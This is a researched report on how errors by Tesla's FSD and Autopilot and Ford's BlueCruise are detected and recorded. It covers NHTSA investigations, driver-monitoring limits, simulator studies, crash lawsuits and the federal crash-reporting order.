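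The letter also says that in 2024 Tesla changed the color of its "FSD Degraded" message from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA asks why, and what Tesla knew about the effect on drivers. Without the chime, a driver who is looking away from the screen has no sound to alert them to the message. There could still be a good reason to remove it, because people learn to ignore alarms that keep sounding when nothing is wrong.

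NHTSA also asks about changes since April 2023 that made FSD slow down less often for visibility problems that weren't there, and whether these changes caused the software to miss more real ones. This tradeoff is common in detectors. If Tesla makes the software less sensitive, drivers get fewer false alarms and less phantom braking, but it will probably also miss more fog.

During the first investigation, Tesla gave NHTSA an internal document called "Radar Saves Us", and the agency now wants everything related to it. The document's contents are not public. Its title sounds like an admission that dropping radar was a mistake, but it could also be ironic or refer to one narrow technical scenario, as Playtech's *Tesla, pusă sub presiune de propriul document „Radar Saves Us”* points out.

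NHTSA also says the circumstances of the nine crashes indicate that drivers may not have known that FSD was impaired, or that they were responsible for intervening. In its letter, NHTSA lists 15 public statements by Tesla and Musk and asks whether each is accurate and whether it implies more capability than the system has. One is Tesla's claim that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions". A driver who had read that would have less reason to take over in a whiteout.

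Tesla's answers were due on August 12, 2026, and have not become public. NHTSA does not appear to have sought a recall or closed the case since then. A chronology in Digital Trends (2026), published after a crash in mid-October, lists the March upgrade as the latest step in the investigation.

### Hazards in plain view: EA22002

NHTSA's investigation of Autopilot, EA22002, produced better evidence than the visibility cases of drivers failing to react to things they could see. In the visibility cases, a driver could argue that the car gave no warning and the road was hard to see. The investigation grew out of the crashes at emergency scenes and ended in April 2024, after Tesla had recalled the system.

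NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes a review of 956 crashes from January 2018 to August 2023 in which Autopilot was initially alleged to have been in use. Investigators used video, event recorders and data logs for 446 crashes. For the other 510, they relied mainly on Tesla's written accounts, though they also had video and logs for some.

| What the review found | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
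|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Tesla lost grip on a slippery road | 145 | 0 |
| Driver apparently switched off the steering by accident | 111 | 0 |
| FSD Beta crash | 75 | 1 |
| Another vehicle was at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Not enough information | 131 | 4 |
| Unrelated to Autopilot, or Autopilot not fully engaged | 81 | 7 |
| Other | 37 | 0 |

NHTSA set aside 377 of the crashes, about four in ten, because another vehicle was at fault, the evidence was insufficient, or Autopilot was either not fully engaged or not relevant. These included 15 of the 29 fatal crashes. An early report that Autopilot was on is therefore weak evidence that it contributed to a crash. The 211 frontal, 145 loss-of-grip and 111 accidental-override crashes add up to 467, the total NHTSA gave when it closed the case.

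The frontal crashes are the most informative about supervision. In 109 of them, investigators had enough data to measure how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard before impact. It was visible for at least 5 seconds in 59 crashes, more than half, including 19 in which it was visible for at least 10 seconds. It was visible for 2 to 5 seconds in 42 crashes and for less than 2 seconds in 8.

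At 70 mph, a car travels about 510 feet in five seconds and needs roughly 235 feet to stop under hard braking. That leaves about 2.7 seconds to notice the hazard and press the brake, which should be enough for someone who is watching the road. In 82% of the 135 incidents where NHTSA could identify the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before the crash or not at all. In 78%, the driver steered that late or not at all.

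The pattern was similar at emergency and roadwork scenes. In an earlier analysis of 16 such crashes, NHTSA found that, where video existed, the scene would have been visible for an average of 8 seconds before impact. In the 11 crashes with further data, no driver took evasive action between 2 and 5 seconds before impact. Autopilot disengaged, on average, less than a second before impact. The forward collision warning sounded in most of the 16 crashes, but only immediately before impact, several seconds later than drivers would have needed it.

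Investigators judged visibility after the fact, knowing where the hazard was. A stopped truck can be in view for some time before a driver realizes that it isn't moving, so some drivers may have had less time to react than the figures suggest. That is still unlikely to explain 19 crashes in which the hazard was visible for 10 seconds. The review can't show how often drivers fail to react, because it contains only crashes and leaves out any cases in which Autopilot drivers saw a stopped vehicle and braked.

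In the accidental-override crashes, drivers seem to have been mistaken about what the car was doing. Autopilot combines automatic steering with cruise control. If the driver turned the wheel hard enough, the automatic steering switched off but the cruise control stayed on, so the car kept its speed and drifted out of its lane. Of the 55 such crashes that investigators examined in detail, 43 happened less than five seconds after the override. A driver who knew that the automatic steering was off would presumably have held the wheel. These crashes are failures of both warning and supervision, even though the software may have worked as Tesla designed it.

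Tesla's competitors mostly avoid this problem. In the rival systems that NHTSA tested, lane centering pauses when the driver steers and resumes afterwards. Autopilot resisted the driver's steering and then switched off, which NHTSA thought could discourage people from taking part in the driving. The agency called Tesla an industry outlier for combining weak checks on the driver with loose limits on where and how people could use the system. Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis, according to Digital Trends, but carried out the recall voluntarily.

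### How a car judges attention

The drivers in these crashes had passed their cars' checks for supervision by meeting Tesla's requirements for staying engaged. A driver can pass these checks without paying attention because the car can't measure attention directly and instead measures something that usually goes with it.

The older method measures the torque, or twisting force, that the driver's hands apply to the steering wheel. If the sensor detects none for some time, the car prompts the driver to hold the wheel. This method is cheap and works in the dark, but it doesn't detect where the driver is looking, so a driver can rest a hand on the wheel while reading a message. The sensor can also miss a driver who is holding the wheel, because a light grip on a straight road may apply too little force to register.

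The newer method uses a camera pointed at the driver's face. Software estimates where the head and eyes are pointing and starts a timer when the driver looks away from the road. This is a much closer measure of attention, but the camera needs a clear view. Digital Trends reports that Tesla's cabin camera has been its primary driver monitor since 2024, and that according to the owner's manual, camera-based monitoring does not work in poor light or when sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes. Even a perfect view of the eyes would not show whether a driver looking straight at a stopped truck was thinking about something else.

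Ford's BlueCruise uses both methods, which the NTSB has described in detail. In the mode that requires hands on the wheel, the car displays a message after 15 seconds without steering force. In both modes, a camera tracks the driver's gaze, and the car issues an alert when the driver has looked away from the road for five continuous seconds. If the driver doesn't look back, the alerts become more urgent, adding sound and then vibration. Eventually the car brakes, to 6 mph if it detects the lane lines and there is no vehicle ahead, or to a complete stop if it doesn't detect the lines. BlueCruise can therefore leave a nearly stationary vehicle in a highway lane, much like the one in the Interstate 4 crash.

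The monitor can miss distraction in a driver who never looks away for five seconds at a time. A forward glance of 0.2 seconds resets the timer, so the monitor does not total several long looks at a screen. Ford designed the monitor to detect distraction, not drowsiness or impairment. Ford's separate drowsiness alert relies on detecting unsteady steering, so it works only when the driver is steering by hand.

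### Two BlueCruise crashes

These limitations mattered in two crashes in early 2024, which killed three people. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026) describes both in detail. In each, a Ford Mustang Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a stationary vehicle on a highway at night at more than 70 mph, and neither the driver nor the car braked or steered.

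In San Antonio, Texas, on February 24, the driver was following navigation directions to a charging station. In the last five seconds before the crash, the car traveled almost 550 feet. During that time, he repeatedly looked at the central screen for 1 to 1.6 seconds at a time and looked at the road three times, for at most 0.4 seconds in total. The monitoring system still classed him as attentive, with medium to high confidence, and gave no alert.

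Earlier in the trip, the car had twice displayed a message telling him to put his hands on the wheel, and both times he did so within two seconds. This suggests that a reminder can quickly get a driver's hands back on the wheel. But some minutes later, in the last five seconds before the car hit a stopped Honda, he was looking mostly at the screen, so the effect of the reminders had either worn off or never included where he looked.

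In Philadelphia on March 3, the driver killed two people who were in cars that had stopped in the left lane. She was impaired by alcohol, which cannabis may have made worse, and was driving 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone. The NTSB thinks she was probably also using her phone. Ford's monitor could not distinguish between a driver looking at the road and one looking at an object held in the same line of sight, so she could have used the phone without triggering an alert.

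The drivers also lacked important information about the cars. Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control does not slow for vehicles that its sensors have never registered as moving. Ford designed it this way because at high speed the sensors can mistake a sign or an overpass for a stopped car, and sudden braking would endanger the traffic behind. The owner's manual warns that the system is not a collision-avoidance system, but it does not specifically mention this limitation. Automatic emergency braking can respond to stationary vehicles, but Ford told the NTSB it did not expect the current generation to do so reliably in conditions like these.

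This warning failure differs from Tesla's. In the visibility cases, Tesla's software did not detect the fog or glare in time. Ford's engineers knew before the car was sold that the cruise control would ignore some stopped vehicles, so they could have told every driver in advance. The crashes also weaken the idea that radar alone would solve Tesla's problem. Each Ford had five radars, but Ford did not trust them enough and had programmed the cruise control to ignore some of what they detected.

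In both crashes, the vehicle ahead had swerved around the stopped car moments earlier. The driver ahead changed lanes safely in San Antonio, but the one in Philadelphia lost control after avoiding the stopped cars and hit the barriers. An attentive driver could therefore avoid the hazard, though perhaps not easily.

The NTSB attributed both BlueCruise crashes mainly to the driver's failure to respond, and found that overreliance on the automation had contributed to the distraction. It found that the system's inability to detect the stationary car also contributed to the San Antonio crash. It recommended that Ford's new cars track the total time drivers spend on short glances away from the road over a longer period, and distinguish looking at the road from looking at an object held in front of it. AutoGuide's *Fatal Ford BlueCruise Crashes Caused By System's Glaring Limitations* reports that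 Ford promised to seriously consider the recommendations and pointed out that alcohol had impaired one of the drivers. NHTSA is separately investigating BlueCruise.

### Experiments with silent failures

Crash investigations include only drivers who failed, but researchers can measure how often drivers succeed by making the automation fail without warning in a simulator. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, did this with 48 drivers aged 23 to 42, all of whom said they were familiar with driver assistance or owned a car that had it.

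Each driver rode around a simulated city while the automation failed to respond to six hazards. Three were in plain view, such as a pedestrian crossing against a red light. The other three were hidden at first, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle. Each hazard, or a clue to it, was visible for 8 to 15 seconds. Half of the drivers made the trip in daylight and half in darkness.

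The drivers took over in 186 of 218 recorded events, or 85%, and did nothing in the other 32. Six hazards for each of 48 drivers should have produced 288 events, so about a quarter are missing from these figures. In the paper's statistical model, the odds that a driver took over were about 15 times lower at night than by day, and about 9 times lower for hidden hazards than for visible ones.

The 85% success rate may be too high. The simulator counted a takeover as soon as the driver turned the wheel more than 10 degrees or pressed the brake more than a tenth of the way, then skipped the rest of the event, so we don't know if the car would have missed the pedestrian. On average, drivers acted about 1.1 seconds before the collision would have happened. At 30 mph, a car covers about 48 feet in that time and needs about 43 feet to stop under hard braking, so a typical takeover left almost no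 margin.

The drivers also knew what to expect. They had practiced with a silent failure beforehand, and then met six more in probably about half an hour. Failures on real roads are much rarer. If a system needed correcting once every 1,000 miles, someone averaging 30 mph would watch it drive correctly for about 33 hours between errors. People find it hard to stay alert for something that almost never happens, and they come to trust a machine that keeps working, which researchers call automation complacency. Better software can make this worse, because the driver sees even fewer errors. The simulator may also have made people less careful than in a real car, but this seems unlikely to have offset the effect of frequent, expected failures.

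Wang and colleagues also summarize earlier experiments on silent failures. In one by Louw and colleagues, the automation stopped keeping the car in its lane, and drivers who were busy with another task responded more slowly and strayed out of the lane more often. Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues found that people braked later after a silent failure than when they were driving by hand. A supervisor who is looking in the right direction may still be slower to react than someone driving by hand, because the supervisor first has to work out that the car is not going to act.

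The Guangzhou team tested whether a better display would help. One group of drivers saw colored boxes around the objects the system had detected, so a pedestrian without a box was a sign that the system had missed them. A second group saw a green line showing the car's planned path, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither.

The boxes raised drivers' awareness of the situation by 0.6 points compared with no display, on a questionnaire with an average score of 5.2 and a highest score of 7. The green line did not measurably improve awareness, but both it and the combined display increased trust. More trust is not clearly a benefit during a silent failure, when the drivers should have trusted the system less.

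None of the displays had a statistically significant direct effect on whether drivers took over. Drivers who were more aware took over more often, however, and the researchers think the displays help indirectly by raising awareness. With 12 drivers per display, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The results suggest that a display can make drivers more attentive without a chime or a demand to hold the wheel. But drivers have to look at the windshield to benefit, and the driver in San Antonio barely looked at it.

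### The Fairfield crash

Late on October 13, 2026, a Tesla drove into a closed section of Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California, at freeway speed and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring the two officers inside. The California Highway Patrol had closed four lanes with flares and cones while it investigated an earlier fatal crash. According to CBS News' *Video shows Tesla hit CHP car on I-80 in Fairfield*, the Tesla's driver told investigators that he had been asleep and that the car was in Full Self-Driving mode.

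When Digital Trends reported on the crash, investigators had not independently confirmed that FSD was active at impact, and the main evidence was the driver's statement. Mint's *Tesla driver allegedly asleep with Full Self-Driving on* (2026) adds that the patrol gave no details about whether the system had been on throughout. A driver who has just injured two officers has a reason to blame the car, although admitting he was asleep does not clear him. He could also be mistaken about which system was on, or have switched it off without realizing, like the drivers in NHTSA's review of Autopilot.

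If FSD was off, this was an ordinary crash caused by a sleeping driver, and it doesn't belong in a count of the system's errors. If it was on, the car made a driving error by going through a marked closure toward a stationary vehicle. The supervision also failed, and the warning may have failed too, either because the monitor didn't detect that the driver was asleep or because its alerts didn't wake him.

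Tesla's logs could show whether FSD was engaged and what alerts the car gave. Cabin camera footage, if the car saved any, could show how long the driver's eyes had been closed. If he had nodded off two seconds before the crash, a monitor like Ford's, which allows five seconds, would not yet have reacted. If he had been asleep for ten minutes, the monitor would have had plenty of time to detect it and stop the car before it reached the flares.

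## How an error on the road becomes a record

Who records an error depends largely on how it ends. The Fairfield crash will leave many records because it put two police officers in hospital. If the Tesla had driven into the closed lanes but stopped just short of the patrol car, there might be no record outside the company.

### From an unnoticed error to a death

An error that nobody notices usually goes unrecorded. The car rarely flags it, since software that detected the error would probably have avoided it. Errors that the driver notices and tolerates are nearly as hard to find. InsideEVs' *Critics Slam Tesla's Gamification Of FSD As Driver Hits 25,000-Mile Streak* describes a video from David Moss, the owner who crossed the US without intervening, in which his car drives over a huge pothole and through a do-not-enter sign to park. An intervention count would miss these errors if he did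 not intervene, and we know about them only because he films his trips.

Tesla can log when a driver intervenes. According to Electrek, Tesla evidently tracks the distance between disengagements, because its monthly reports mention the measure, but the company doesn't share the data. Companies that test autonomous vehicles in California must report every year how far they drove and when a safety driver took control because of a technical failure or other concern. The rule doesn't apply to FSD users because FSD is a Level 2 system. The test companies covered more than 9 million miles in the year to November 2025 (California DMV, 2026), a distance FSD users drive in about eight hours at the pace of April 2026.

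A near miss may reach the public only through the driver. *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much* (Lambert, 2026) reports that one driver said in August 2026 that a Tesla on FSD v14.3.7 had failed to stop at an active rail crossing and nearly driven into a train. The car can also log signs of a near miss, such as automatic emergency braking. techAU's *Driving with FSD enabled is definitively safer after 160 million km* relays Tesla's figures for a year in Australia and New Zealand, which show one such activation per 17,432 km on FSD and one collision per 1.78 million km. That works out at about 9,200 activations and 90 collisions, or roughly 100 possible near misses for every crash. Some of the activations were probably false alarms. The figures may also leave out some of the most serious events, because a driver who brakes hard switches FSD off, and Tesla may then count the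 braking as manual driving.

Tesla counts a collision if an airbag deploys or the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h (5 mph) within 150 milliseconds, according to Tesla Mag's *Une collision grave tous les 9,7 millions de km*. In North America, Tesla recorded 1,579 serious collisions with FSD over twelve months, and its published rate implies about 5,400 lighter ones. Insurers and police learn of some of the lighter collisions, but NHTSA learns of few because its reporting order doesn't cover most of them. Tesla itself may not record a scrape at walking pace.

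A crash that deploys an airbag normally produces a recording in the car, a data upload, a police report and an insurance claim, and the maker has to tell NHTSA once it learns of the crash. A fatal crash also brings in specialist police investigators and often leads to a lawsuit. Even so, deaths that involve automation are hard to count. BGR's *Tesla's FSD Feature May Be Popular With Seniors* cites a website's estimate that Autopilot or FSD was active in 65 fatal crashes as of November 2025. NHTSA's review of Autopilot showed that an early report of the system being on is weak evidence that it contributed to a crash, so the software may not have contributed to some of the 65.

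### Data from the car

An event data recorder is a memory, usually in the airbag controller, that saves a few seconds of speed, braking and accelerator data from before an impact. The recorder locks the data if an airbag deploys, but a later event can overwrite data from a crash too light to deploy one. The data stay in the car until someone with the right equipment and legal permission downloads them. They include no video, and the standard data set doesn't show whether a Level 2 system was on. An investigator may therefore learn that a car didn't brake, but not whether the driver was relying on the software to brake.

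Tesla took its 8 km/h (5 mph) threshold from US federal rules. It suits collisions between cars but not with people. A two-tonne car that hits a 75 kg pedestrian at 40 mph loses only about 1.4 mph, so the impact alone wouldn't reach the threshold. This may partly explain why Tesla took seven months to report the pedestrian death of November 2023, though NHTSA doesn't give a reason.

Telemetry can show much more than the recorder can. *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) describes how Tesla collects it. After a crash, the car's computer compiles its data into a package called a snapshot, compresses it and sends it to Tesla wirelessly. Tesla's system unpacks the files, spreads them across its servers and indexes them by the computer's ID and by trip. Engineers can then make an augmented video, which shows the camera's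 view overlaid with what the software detected and planned.

The upload can take only moments, but it happens only if the crash triggers a snapshot and the car has a connection. Staff must also be able to find the data afterwards, and Tesla has told NHTSA that gaps in its data and labeling kept it from identifying some crashes in poor visibility. The larger problem for outsiders is that a company with a commercial interest in the results decides what to save and publish.

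Tesla also gives drivers a Safety Score from 0 to 100, which estimates their collision risk. In the current version, every mile with FSD engaged scores 100, according to Tesla's *Safety Score*. Tesla's *Previous Safety Score Versions* describes an earlier formula that ignored miles on FSD and the five seconds after it switched off. Either method makes sense for judging how someone drives by hand. But a mile in which FSD ran a red light would also score 100, so the score can't be used to find the software's errors.

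### Reports from drivers

Tesla has long asked drivers why they took over, first with a button that flagged a situation and later with optional voice notes, according to Not Tesla App's *FSD Beta v11*. Since late April 2026, it has required an answer. Electrek's *Tesla now forces drivers to give feedback when intervening on ‘Full Self-Driving’* reports that a prompt stays on the screen until the driver records a voice note or chooses "Preference", "Discomfort", "Navigation" or "Critical". The feedback arrives within seconds, while the driver still remembers the event, but some drivers admit to tapping an option at random to clear the screen.

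Random taps could make the "Critical" label unreliable because critical takeovers are rare. If one takeover in 35 is truly critical, as figures from volunteer drivers roughly suggest, and one driver in five picks at random from the four options, about two-thirds of the "Critical" labels would be wrong. Tesla can check labels against video, but only if it has the staff or software to do so.

Drivers also have a new reason not to intervene. FSD v14.3.3 displays the miles driven since the last intervention, according to Tesla Oracle's *Tesla FSD v14.3.3 (2026.14.6.6) adds a new FSD intervention-free live streak counter*. InsideEVs reports that some drivers ignore minor errors to keep a streak going, while others force the car to pull over by unbuckling their seatbelt or pressing the park button. Forcing the car to pull over doesn't reset the counter, even though the driver has effectively taken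 over.

Owners can file a complaint with the regulator, NHTSA, online or by phone. They identify the vehicle and describe what happened, and the agency publishes the account without personal details and without verifying it first. Some owners file the same day, while others wait months until a recall or a news story prompts them. Owners often leave out the software version or confuse Autopilot with FSD.

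Complaints are most useful for errors that startle people and happen repeatedly, such as the red-light violations at one intersection in Joppa. They are poor evidence about failures that drivers can't see, such as cameras blinded by glare. In the phantom-braking case, Tesla held about 22 reports for each one that NHTSA received. We can't multiply other complaints by 22 to estimate the true number of errors, because drivers may be less willing to report some errors than others. They have no reason to hide that their car braked for a shadow, but if it ran a red light, they may worry about admitting to a traffic offense.

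Dashcam footage is better evidence than memory, if someone saves it before the camera records over it. It can appear online within hours, but people tend to post alarming failures or flawless trips, and uneventful drives with one clumsy lane change get little attention. Uploaders also choose where a clip begins, and the footage rarely shows the driver's feet, so viewers usually can't see whether the driver pressed a pedal.

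### Police, insurers and courts

Police write a report when they attend a crash, or when local law requires the drivers to report one. Reports on ordinary crashes are usually ready within days or weeks, while an investigation of a death can take months. Officers can establish where the vehicles were, who was hurt and what witnesses saw without help from the carmaker. To find out whether automation was in use, they often depend on the driver, who may be mistaken or want to shift the blame. They never hear about most near misses or most cases where the driver intervenes.

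An insurance file begins with a claim, so it leaves out damage that the owner pays for or ignores. Insurers have a financial reason to investigate expensive crashes, but they may not know whether a system was on, and they rarely publish their files. Some are starting to use data on the automation. techAU reports that Zurich Australia now takes FSD use into account when it sets premiums, and argues that this confirms Tesla's telemetry. A discount shows that an insurer expects FSD users to have cheaper claims, but not whether the reason is the software, the choice of roads or the kind of people who use FSD.

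Lawsuits can force a company to hand over data it would otherwise keep private, but they are slow and cover few events, because someone must be hurt badly enough to make a case worthwhile. Many cases also settle before the evidence becomes public. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that Tesla had settled at least four such cases before trial. The public court record therefore comes mostly from plaintiffs who refused to settle and waited for trial.

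### The crowdsourced tracker

Tesla does not publish its intervention data, so people who want to compare software versions use the FSD Community Tracker, where volunteer drivers report their trips. The rules on its site define a disengagement as a takeover where the driver had to steer, brake or press the accelerator. A disengagement is critical if it concerned safety, for example because the car was about to hit something, run a red light or drive on the wrong side of the road. The tracker treats wrong-lane errors as non-critical, although NHTSA includes some of them in its investigation of traffic violations. The tracker uses "intervention" only for small corrections, such as a tap on the accelerator.

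For *The Tracker Shows a Collapse*, Roth extracted the tracker's data up to mid-2026 and found 387 contributors, about one for every 4,500 people who now pay for FSD. The table gives the results for recent versions.

| FSD version | Miles per critical disengagement | City miles per critical disengagement | Drives with no critical disengagement | Drives with no disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
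| 12.5 | 273 | 129 | 93.2% | 74.0% |
| 13.2 | 444 | 217 | 96.5% | 80.2% |
| 14.1 | 9,263 | 4,109 | 99.8% | 84.1% |
| 14.2 | 1,642 | 696 | 98.9% | 83.1% |
| 14.3 | 1,750 | 853 | 99.0% | 64.5% |

In June 2026, the tracker's figure for all of version 14 was 1,950 miles per critical disengagement. The improvement since version 13 is large enough that it is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain.

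The figure for v14.1 is the least reliable. Only a small early-access group used that version, and one extra critical event among a few can cut the average by a third or more. Roth thinks the later drop came mainly from this shortage of data, not from worse software. In support, he found that excluding people with under 50 miles barely changed the results, and that 17 contributors with usable data on both versions 13 and 14 did slightly better on 14. He describes the uncertainty around v14.1 as very wide, but the range in his code is only 9,138 to 9,388 miles. A normal 95% interval that narrow would require about 21,000 critical disengagements over nearly 200 million miles, far more than a few hundred volunteers could have driven on an early release.

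The tracker's figures for earlier versions were similarly unstable. Fortune (2025) reported that in January 2025 Elon Musk praised tracker data showing 724 highway miles per critical intervention for v13.2, up from 85 for v12.5. A month later, with almost twice as many miles logged on version 13, the highway figure had fallen to 624, according to Electrek.

The drop in drives with no disengagement, from 83% on v14.2 to 65% on v14.3, is harder to interpret. Roth blames v14.3.2, which had problems with phantom braking and navigation, and sees a recovery in v14.3.3. He may be right, but v14.3.3 also added the on-screen streak counter, so some of the recovery could have come from drivers not disengaging for small errors, to keep their streaks.

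The contributors are volunteers, mostly experienced and keen FSD users in North America, who choose their own routes and decide which disengagements were critical. They may know which junctions their car handles badly and avoid those junctions or take over early. Location also seems to matter a lot. Roth's figures show 2,524 miles per critical disengagement in Texas and 345 in California, so the overall average could rise just because Texans logged more trips. The tracker is reasonable evidence of a large change between versions, but it doesn't measure how often a typical owner has to prevent a crash.

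### *Benavides v. Tesla*

On the evening of April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

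The car uploaded a snapshot to Tesla almost immediately and then marked its own copy for deletion, which Thadani and Siddiqui describe as standard practice. About two months later, a Florida Highway Patrol investigator took the car's computers to a Tesla service center, where a technician gave him some data and told him it was corrupted. When the plaintiffs asked for the crash data in 2023, Tesla searched its indexes, did not find the snapshot and concluded the car had never sent one.

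In October 2024, a hacker working for the plaintiffs found the snapshot in a copy of the Autopilot computer's memory, along with confirmation that Tesla had received it. The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding the data, steering the police investigator away from it and trying to delete it. A Tesla software engineer testified that someone at the company had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy on its central database. Tesla admitted it had held the data from the start, but called its failure to find it a reasonable mistake or, at worst, negligence. Its lawyer said the company had been "clumsy". Judge Beth Bloom found insufficient evidence that Tesla had acted intentionally, but she ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' costs of recovering the data.

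Without the snapshot, we couldn't have known whether the car had detected the SUV. The augmented video shows that the car detected a vehicle from about 170 feet and a pedestrian from about 116 feet, and planned a path straight through the SUV. At least part of the error therefore seems to lie in planning. To classify the crash fully, we would also need to know what McGee was doing with the pedals, because a driver who presses the accelerator can override the car's braking.

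Both sides said the video helped them. Tesla argued that McGee would have had plenty of time to react if he had been watching the road, and the plaintiffs argued that the car should have warned him that the road was ending. In the video, the car detected the SUV from 170 feet away, which is less than two seconds at 62 mph. Stopping from that speed takes about 185 feet under hard braking, so the car could no longer have stopped in time, though it could have hit the SUV much more slowly. The plaintiffs also said that other log data would show the radar detecting the SUV from over 350 feet, nearly four seconds before impact. If so, there was time for a useful warning, though that does not excuse McGee for not watching the road.

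In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Tesla's share of the compensatory damages was about $43 million, and the jury awarded another $200 million in punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Tesla asked for a new trial, arguing among other things that the judge should not have admitted the evidence about the data dispute. Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the trial evidence more than supported it, according to The Daily Record's *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash* (2026).

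Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia backed Tesla in July and asked the court to at least reduce the punitive damages. In September, the plaintiffs replied that the jury had heard enough to conclude that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). On November 9, Curley reported that Tesla was again blaming the driver's recklessness (2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The court does not appear to have ruled since then.

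Plaintiffs in a new case might not be able to recover the data the same way. The hacker told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened access and that he could not extract the snapshot from a car that crashed today.

### Which sources cover which events

The entries below are rough judgments for a Tesla using FSD in the United States.

| Source | Unnoticed error | Intervention | Near miss | Minor crash | Airbag crash | Death |
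|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event data recorder | No | No | No | Sometimes | Yes | Usually |
| Telemetry and video sent to Tesla | Rarely | Usually | Sometimes | Sometimes | Usually | Usually |
| Driver's feedback to Tesla | No | Usually | If the driver took over | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely |
| Crowdsourced tracker | No | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely |
| Owner complaint to NHTSA | No | Rarely | Rarely | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
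| Dashcam or social media video | Rarely | Rarely | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Police report | No | No | Rarely | Sometimes | Usually | Yes |
| Insurance claim | No | No | No | Sometimes | Usually | Usually |
| Lawsuit | No | No | No | Rarely | Sometimes | Often |

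## Reporting a crash to the US regulator, and reading the published reports

Crash reports that companies send to NHTSA are the closest thing the United States has to a national record of crashes involving driving automation. The agency has required these reports since 2021 under Standing General Order 2021-01 (the General Order), and it publishes most of their contents in spreadsheets. The current version of the order, the third amendment, took effect on June 16, 2025.

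Carmakers were already sending NHTSA "early-warning" reports about deaths and injuries. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026), which justifies the order to the White House budget office, explains why these reports were of little use for studying automation. A carmaker had to report a death only if someone had claimed or alleged a defect. The reports arrived quarterly and did not identify cars with Level 2 or automated driving systems. Small carmakers did not have to report injuries, and a company that only operated automated cars usually had to report nothing.

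Suppose a Tesla on Autopilot runs a stop sign and kills someone, and the victim's family blames the driver. If nobody alleges a defect in the car, Tesla files no early-warning report. If the family's lawyer alleges one a year later, NHTSA may not hear of the crash until after the car has been scrapped. The General Order requires the company to report the crash within days, whether or not anyone has alleged a defect.

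### Deciding whether to report

A company can work out whether the order applies to a crash by answering five questions.

1. **Is the company on NHTSA's list?** In spring 2026 the list had 106 names, including carmakers, software suppliers and taxi operators. Owners and independent dealers have no duty to report. If two listed companies are responsible for the same car, one report is enough unless they have materially different information.
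2. **Was there a crash on a public road?** A crash is any physical impact with another road user or with property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. The company's car need not have touched anything. If it brakes suddenly and the driver behind swerves into a third car, it counts as involved because it contributed to the impact.
3. **Was the system engaged?** It counts as engaged if it was active at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the end of the crash. An attempt to switch it on in that period also counts, even if the system refused.
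4. **Does the company have notice?** Notice means information from any source, such as the car's telemetry, a customer complaint, a lawsuit or a news story. The company does not have to have verified it.
5. **How serious was the crash?** The answer determines the deadline, which differs between Level 2 systems and automated driving systems.

| Result of the crash | Level 2 system | Automated driving system |
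|---|---|---|
| Someone died or went to hospital for treatment | Five days | Five days |
| A vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist or other vulnerable road user | Five days | Five days |
| An air bag deployed in any of the vehicles | Five days | Five days |
| A tow truck removed any of the vehicles | No report | Five days |
| Property damage probably exceeds $1,000 | No report | 15th of the next month |
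| Less damage, but the company's car hit something or was the only vehicle | No report | 15th of the next month |
| Less damage, and another vehicle hit the company's car | No report | No report |

Each row applies only if none of the rows above it does. The five days are calendar days and start when the company receives notice. Monthly reports are also based on the month in which the company receives notice.

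Suppose a car slides into a guardrail and has to be towed away, but nobody is hurt, no air bag deploys, and the car has not hit a pedestrian or cyclist. If the car is a driverless taxi, the company must report the crash within five days of learning about it. If it is a private car with a Level 2 system engaged, the company does not have to report the crash, even if the software made the same mistake.

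If a scrape does $1,500 of damage to a parked car, a taxi company that learns of it on March 20 has until April 15 to report it, while the maker of a Level 2 system does not have to report it. If the damage were only $500, the taxi company would still have to report the crash if its taxi drove into the parked car, but not if the taxi was standing still and another car reversed into it.

A taxi fleet will therefore produce more reports than a Level 2 fleet with exactly the same crashes. The first step in comparing the two is to discard the reports required only for automated systems. The remaining counts are still not crash rates, which also require the distance driven.

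### What the 2025 amendment changed

NHTSA kept the order after the Trump administration took office in 2025, but relaxed its reporting requirements. Some people had expected the agency to repeal it, according to *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, a briefing by the law firm Sidley. Companies previously had one day to report a death, a hospital visit or a collision with a vulnerable road user, and ten days to update that report. They now have five days to report, and they update the report the following month if they learn something important. They no longer have to report every minor collision involving an automated system, or send a monthly form to confirm that nothing has happened.

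NHTSA says the one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, while its own follow-up often did not start for several days. Most companies also contact the agency directly about particularly noteworthy crashes. If that is right, the extra four days hinder investigators little. They could matter if evidence disappears quickly, but the longer delay is often between the crash and when the company learns of it, which the amendment did not change.

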